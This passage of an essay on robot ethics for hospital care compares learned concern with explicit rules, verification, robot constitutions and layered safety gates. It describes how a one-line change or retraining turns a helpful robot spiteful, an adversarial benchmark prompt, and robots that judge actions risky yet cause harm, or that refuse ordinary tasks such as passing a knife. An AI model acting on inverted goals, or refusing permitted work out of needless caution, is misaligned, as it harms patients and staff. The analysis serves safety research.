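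Shared feeling can sometimes lead a person to act well when reasoning fails. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has learned that helping a slave escape is stealing. He decides he ought to turn in his friend Jim but finds he can't. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, whose account of moral responsibility Véliz draws on, thinks Huck deserves praise because he responds to Jim's humanity, even though he believes he is doing wrong.

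Huck is probably the best example for those who want to start with empathy. His feelings are better than the rule he was taught, but he never works out that the rule is wrong. He concludes that he is wicked, and might well return the next runaway if he didn't know them.

### Ethics without general rules

Huck's case also raises the question of whether a good agent needs general rules at all. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that it does not. His view, called particularism, starts from the idea that a consideration can count in favour of an action in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. Borrowing a book from someone normally gives you a reason to return it to them. But Dancy thinks it may give you no reason at all if you find out that they stole the book from a library.

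A patient's pain could work like this on a ward. It is usually a reason for the robot to stop what it is doing, but during physiotherapy the ache of a weak muscle may be a reason to continue, because it may show that the exercise is working. A particularist would say that a good therapist sees which kind of case this is without applying a principle that covers both.

If particularism is true, a robot that never arrives at general rules could fail the general rule test and still have as much ethics as a wise person. The rule robot would have a mistaken idea of morality. But Pitti couldn't use this defence without giving up part of his claim, since he says that robots can learn abstract rules.

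The main objection is about learning. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that people learn what "right" means from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. If right actions followed no pattern, the examples would not help a learner judge new cases. So there must be a pattern, and a description of it would be a principle, however complicated. The argument applies directly to a robot that learns from its patients. Unless their cases have something in common that the robot can pick up, there is no reason to expect its experience to help with the next patient.

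Dancy replies that a learner can go by similarity to typical cases, as neural networks do, without any statable principle connecting them. Marcello Guarini tested something like this in 2006 by training small neural networks to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. He gave them no principles, and they did fairly well on new cases. But he doubted that this would be enough for reconsidering a case by comparing it with others and asking which difference matters. The robot would need this ability to criticise its upbringing.

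Under particularism, then, a robot may not need rules, but it still needs reasons for what it does. Dancy's good judge can explain what counted for and against an action in the case at hand. If the ward robot left the man on the edge of his bed because the other call sounded more urgent, it needs no rule about which calls come first, but his family would still expect it to be able to explain why it left.

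## What do explicit rules add, and can the two approaches be combined?

After the man's fall, the ward sister could write a rule that the robot must not leave a patient sitting on the edge of a bed unless a member of staff is there. She doesn't need to know how engineers trained the robot. If its software checks every planned movement against its rules, the new rule can take effect that night in every robot the hospital owns. Anyone can read the rule and argue for a change if they find it too strict.

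Correcting a learned disposition takes longer. Trainers would have to stage many near-falls, hope that the robot picks up what they have in common, and check that it hasn't become worse at something else, such as answering urgent calls. They would need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the robot makes the mistake less than once in 1,000 occasions. If it kept learning afterwards, those results would gradually stop applying to it.

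When a robot follows explicit rules, engineers can sometimes prove how it will behave instead of relying on trials. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking, in which a program checks every state that a model of a system can reach for violations of a requirement. They modelled a robot's ethical decision-making and verified that the robot always acts to keep people from harm if it can. But such a proof assumes that the robot's information is correct, so a verified robot could still let a patient fall if its camera mistook the patient for a pile of bedding.

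Rules also have gaps and conflicts. The sister's rule does not cover a patient slumped in a chair, and it conflicts with any rule to answer emergency calls at once. In Asimov's story "Runaround," a robot is sent to fetch vital supplies from a dangerous pool, but it runs in circles around the pool because its duty to obey orders conflicts with its duty to protect itself. Dennis and colleagues handle conflicts by ranking the individuals first and then the outcomes. They admit that this is too simple for a home robot that has to choose between protecting someone's privacy and reporting a problem. Their system also cannot work out the ranking itself, so somebody has to supply it.

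### A robot that simulates its next move

Alan Winfield had already seen a robot get stuck between two options. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot with a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts what the robot and others around it will do next. According to Robohub, a robotics news site, the engine could simulate about 30 possible actions every half second. It blocked those with bad results and let the robot's ordinary controller choose among the rest.

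The rule robot checks only its own movements, whereas this one checks what would happen to others. It simulates doing nothing as one of its possible actions, so it can count inaction as a cause of harm. This addresses the neglect that a robot might treat as permissible if it had learned only from reprimands for rough handling.

In the experiments, the danger was a hole, and other robots played the people. When one of them headed for the hole, the robot being tested left its route and blocked the other's path, making it turn aside. When two headed for the hole at once, the tested robot often hesitated, and in 14 of 33 runs it saved neither. Winfield (2014) describes its "dithering" in one such run.

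The robot probably hesitated because its engine started afresh every half second. If both rescues looked about equally good, a small change in anyone's position could reverse the choice, and the robot turned round before reaching either person. Shared distress would not obviously help, since a robot equally distressed for two people faces the same tie. A rule to finish a rescue once begun, unless the first person steps back from the hole unaided, would break the tie. Engineers can see the need for such a rule by replaying the engine's predictions and its scores for each action.

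Winfield calls the robot "minimally ethical" and does not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical. The robot considers only consequences, which a simulator can estimate. According to a post on Robohub, it is much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue. A promise to phone a sleeping patient's daughter would give a robot like Winfield's no more reason to call than it would give an empathic robot.

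### Changing one line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, then showed how easily such a robot can turn bad. They used two Nao robots, one of which stood in for a woman playing a guessing game. There were two buttons on the floor, one of which won and one of which lost. The player did not know which was which, but her robot helper did. The helper could do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either one. For each option, it predicted where both of them would end up and gave each final position a score:

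q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres from the losing button. Someone standing on that button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away scores almost 1. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of code that determined whose score counted:

| What the helper maximised | What it did |
|---|---|
| The player's score | Pointed out the winning button if she was heading for the losing one |
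| Its own score | Went to the winning button itself, whatever she was doing |
| Minus the player's score | Pointed her to the losing button if she was heading for the winning one |

The helper's knowledge of the game and its predictions about the player were the same in every version. If a robot understood people better, it would be more helpful in the first version but more dangerous in the third.

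Learned empathy is not obviously safer. Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agent has a similar line, which contains the weight w. Setting w to zero would make the agent selfish, and setting it below zero would make it spiteful, without affecting its skill at reading its partner.

A robot whose concern came entirely from training might have no single line of code that a saboteur could change to make it harmful. This would make sabotage harder for someone who can only edit the code, but not for someone who can retrain the robot, as GPT-4o's training on insecure code showed. If the robot keeps learning on the ward, people without access to its software can also corrupt it, for example by praising it whenever it frightens a patient.

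Tampering with written rules is also easier to detect. The hospital can compare the robot's rules with an approved copy every morning. It can do the same with a trained network that has stopped learning. But a robot that learns on the job should change from day to day, so a difference from yesterday's copy wouldn't show that someone had tampered with it.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider making robots confirm their rules with a secure server and disabling any robot that fails the check. They doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that preventing misuse requires laws as well as engineering. That seems right both for robots given explicit rules and for robots that learn their ethics.

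### Constitutions written from pictures

One way to deal with gaps is to write many more rules, as Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues did at Google DeepMind in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers place before each request to the model controlling the robot. In 2009, roboticists had dismissed building Asimov's laws into robots because nobody knew how to program rules written in English. Language models have largely removed that obstacle.

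The researchers generated their rules as follows:

1. They took ordinary pictures of homes and offices from videos recorded by robots and people.
2. A model suggested a change that would make each scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change.
3. The model described situations that fitted the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules against the bad ones. A picture with an added chainsaw produced a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.
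4. A program combined the rules, leaving out those that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones.
5. For each rule, a model looked for a case where following it would be wrong, amended the rule to cover that case, and repeated the process.

Amending the rule in the last step can make it more sensible. Asimov's ban on injuring humans would rule out surgery, so the amended version required the robot to minimise harm instead.

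Sermanet and colleagues call their method "bottom-up" because it starts from cases. In this report's terms it is a hybrid, because the robot receives finished rules. The robot also has no experience of the cases, most of which are hypothetical and were generated by a model.

To test the constitutions, they built a benchmark called ASIMOV from edited pictures, ethical dilemmas and injury reports from American hospitals. The injury reports supplied questions, but the tested robot constitutions came only from pictures. In one question, a man slicing carrots forgets to use the slicer's guard. The model has to decide whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with human raters. The researchers also ran an "adversary" version, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. These are some of the results for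 Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal score | Adversary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 rules generated from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The researchers' headline figure of 84.3 per cent is the average of the two scores in the bottom row. They acknowledge that the comparison with no constitution is not quite fair. Without a constitution, they asked the model whether an instruction was undesirable, just after telling it to get such judgments backwards. With one, they asked whether the instruction broke the rules.

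In normal use, the rules added little to what the model already knew, and two lines did slightly better than 128 rules. Detailed rules made a large difference only when the model's own judgment was compromised. This is a good reason to give them to a robot that learns its values, since its training may go wrong without anyone noticing. But the longest constitution is roughly 50,000 words. A ward sister won't check a document that long, so it loses much of the benefit of being in writing. Shorter ones can still help. On the injury questions, a six-rule constitution raised Gemini's score from 89.7 to 94.7 per cent.

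A robot still has to apply plain-language rules to what it sees. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. It also flagged cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. The researchers consider the banana result a failure of common sense, but they regard cutting the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

### How engineers keep current robots safe

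Judging whether an instruction is safe is easier than acting safely on it. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang et al., 2026) tested twelve general-purpose models as controllers of a simulated robot arm, in 91 household scenes where following the instruction would cause harm. In one scene, the models were told to close a microwave while a cat stood in the path of the door. When asked whether this was risky, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the danger. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat, but it closed the door and hit the cat.

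Ten of the twelve models judged more than 87 per cent of the instructions risky, yet only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon safely refused in more than 70 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra, for example, judged 89 per cent of the instructions risky but caused harm in 39 per cent of its runs. In about half of the harmful runs, the model's comments never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The models did worst with poisons, putting medicine or cleaning products next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten, in 61 per cent of the runs that called for it.

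Chang and colleagues also tested models that had learned to move a robot by imitating demonstrations. These are much simpler than the imitating robot Pitti has in mind, but they show a weakness of imitation. They almost never held back, and most of them avoided harm because they were bad at the tasks. One model, π0.5, caused harm in 19 per cent of runs, and in 35 per cent after further training on harmless demonstrations. A demonstration of closing a microwave teaches a robot how to close it, but not when to leave it open. A high success rate can also hide unsafe behaviour. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that robot controllers with success rates above 90 per cent were unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes.

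Developers respond by adding layers of protection. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but together likely to stop an accident. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that supervises a separate model for movement. A new benchmark tests whether the supervisor refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the reasoning model stopped a humanoid robot when someone was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. Google DeepMind released a newer version in November, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as safer.

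These layers don't guarantee safety. The model card in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits using the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare, so a hospital could not use it to lift patients. Google DeepMind also warned that an earlier version's ability to stop for people was not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

The best evidence that written rules help comes from *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *LEASH* gives one written safety policy to the model that plans the robot's actions and to three "gates" that can block them. The first gate checks the user's instruction, the second checks each proposed action, and the third checks again just before the robot opens its gripper or pours something. At each gate, a fast model uses the camera images to score safety from 0 to 1, and the robot may proceed only if the score is above a threshold. When a planner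 proposed carrying a cup of water over a laptop, the second gate blocked the movement and the planner found another route.

The simulated tests covered 92 tasks, each run three times:

| Planning model | Harmful runs without LEASH | Harmful runs with LEASH | Safe successes without LEASH | Safe successes with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0.00% | 78.99% | 80.80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 72.10% | 78.62% |
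| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 75.00% | 79.71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | 23.19% | 51.09% |

The robots became safer without doing less, and the checks made runs less than 2 per cent longer for the two models that Zhu and colleagues timed. The policy worked less well with planners that did not follow it. Gemini 4 Argon sometimes seemed not to follow it, and GPT-6 Luna knocked things over and collided with people because it controlled the arm poorly.

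On a physical arm, four models each completed 13 runs without harm. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a robot that caused harm in one run out of five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 13 runs safely. The same models became too cautious around real people. None managed to hand someone a small knife or move a cleaver safely around a hand, and many trials ended without any real attempt. Such a robot would be safe but not much use to a nurse who needs scissors passed across a bed.

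LEASH is the kind of separate module with written rules that Pitti rejects. It requires no retraining, so engineers can add it to a robot however it learned its skills, including through imitation.

### Norms that a robot can state

Zhu and colleagues wrote their policy themselves, but most of the norms of a hospital ward are unwritten. A robot could learn these from the staff and still store them as rules. According to Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, the robot would need to represent norms, activate the right ones in each situation, and learn new ones.

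On this approach, a norm depends on the context, on what members of a community do, and on what they demand of one another. The demands help to separate norms from habits. For example, nearly all the nurses in a hospital may drink tea at four o'clock, while they often forget to wash their hands between patients. A robot that only counted behaviour would learn to value drinking tea more than handwashing, even though everybody insists on handwashing and nobody minds if a colleague skips tea.

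Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, add that a robot needs a moral vocabulary so that it can represent norms, use them in its decisions and talk about them. This gives the hybrid an advantage over a robot with only learned habits. If the hybrid had learned to prefer loud patients, it could report a norm such as "go first to whoever calls loudest". The sister would see at once that this was a bad rule, whereas the same preference might go unnoticed for years in an ordinary learner.

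People will also teach a robot norms that conflict. One nurse might tell it never to wake a patient, and another might tell it to give a patient his tablets at two in the morning. In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson develops a formal method for inferring which norms people believe in from what they say, and for detecting and resolving conflicts between their statements. The method is "defeasible", meaning it can withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives. A robot using a similar method could treat the tablets as an exception, or ask the nurses which instruction takes priority.

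So far, norm competence is closer to a specification than to a finished robot. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no solid model even of how people represent, activate and learn norms. Language models have since made it much easier for a robot to state a norm, but the example of the cat in the microwave's path shows that the robot must also consult the norm when it acts. The gates in LEASH are meant to ensure that it does.

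A robot's report of its norms may also be wrong. If the sister deletes the rule about loud patients but the preference actually comes from the robot's trained network, the robot may keep favouring loud patients. She would have to compare its behaviour before and after the deletion to find out whether it had been using that rule.

### Who does what

A hospital robot could combine these methods by giving each the work that it does best:

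| Part of the robot | Its job | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Cap the force of its grip and stop it in an emergency | Engineers can check them in advance, but only for things the robot measures reliably |
| Learned perception | Notice a wince, a loose bed rail or a cat | Current models recognise most hazards when asked but often overlook them while acting |
| Learned concern | Make people's needs count when no rule mentions them | It produced helping in simulations, where designers chose its strength |
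| Stated norms | Cover promises, consent and whose turn it is | A written policy greatly reduced harm, but its authors did not learn it from a community |

Nobody has tested all four together. The evidence for concern is the weakest, though Chang and colleagues found a hint that it could improve perception. Their models missed the hazard in 70 per cent of harmful runs where no living thing was at risk, compared with 15 to 17 per cent of those where a baby or a kitten was in danger. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings raised the rate of safe refusals from 27 to 37 per cent and cut harm from 37 to 30 per cent. However, the reminder was a sentence in the models' instructions, so the improvement is equally evidence for written instructions.

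The division works quite well for the physiotherapy patient. The robot perceives his pain, and concern gives it a reason to stop. A norm of respecting his consent gives it a reason to continue until he tells it to stop, since he has agreed to the exercises and can end them whenever he likes. The force limit applies throughout.

Fixed limits cause more trouble when a patient starts to slide off the bed. If holding on to him requires a grip above the limit, the robot would let him fall and risk a broken hip to avoid bruising him. Engineers could allow a stronger grip during falls, but the guarantee would then depend on how reliably the robot recognised a fall. It therefore makes sense to keep fixed limits few and reserve them for things that are almost never worth doing.

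The hospital would also have to decide when the robot may learn. If its concern for patients can change during a shift, the staff cannot check that concern beforehand. Engineers could instead train the robot somewhere safe, freeze its values, test them, and release changes in batches, as they do with other software. The robot would be slower to learn from its mistakes, but it could still remember facts about patients, such as that the man in bed four has shingles, because storing a fact does not change how much weight the robot gives his pain.
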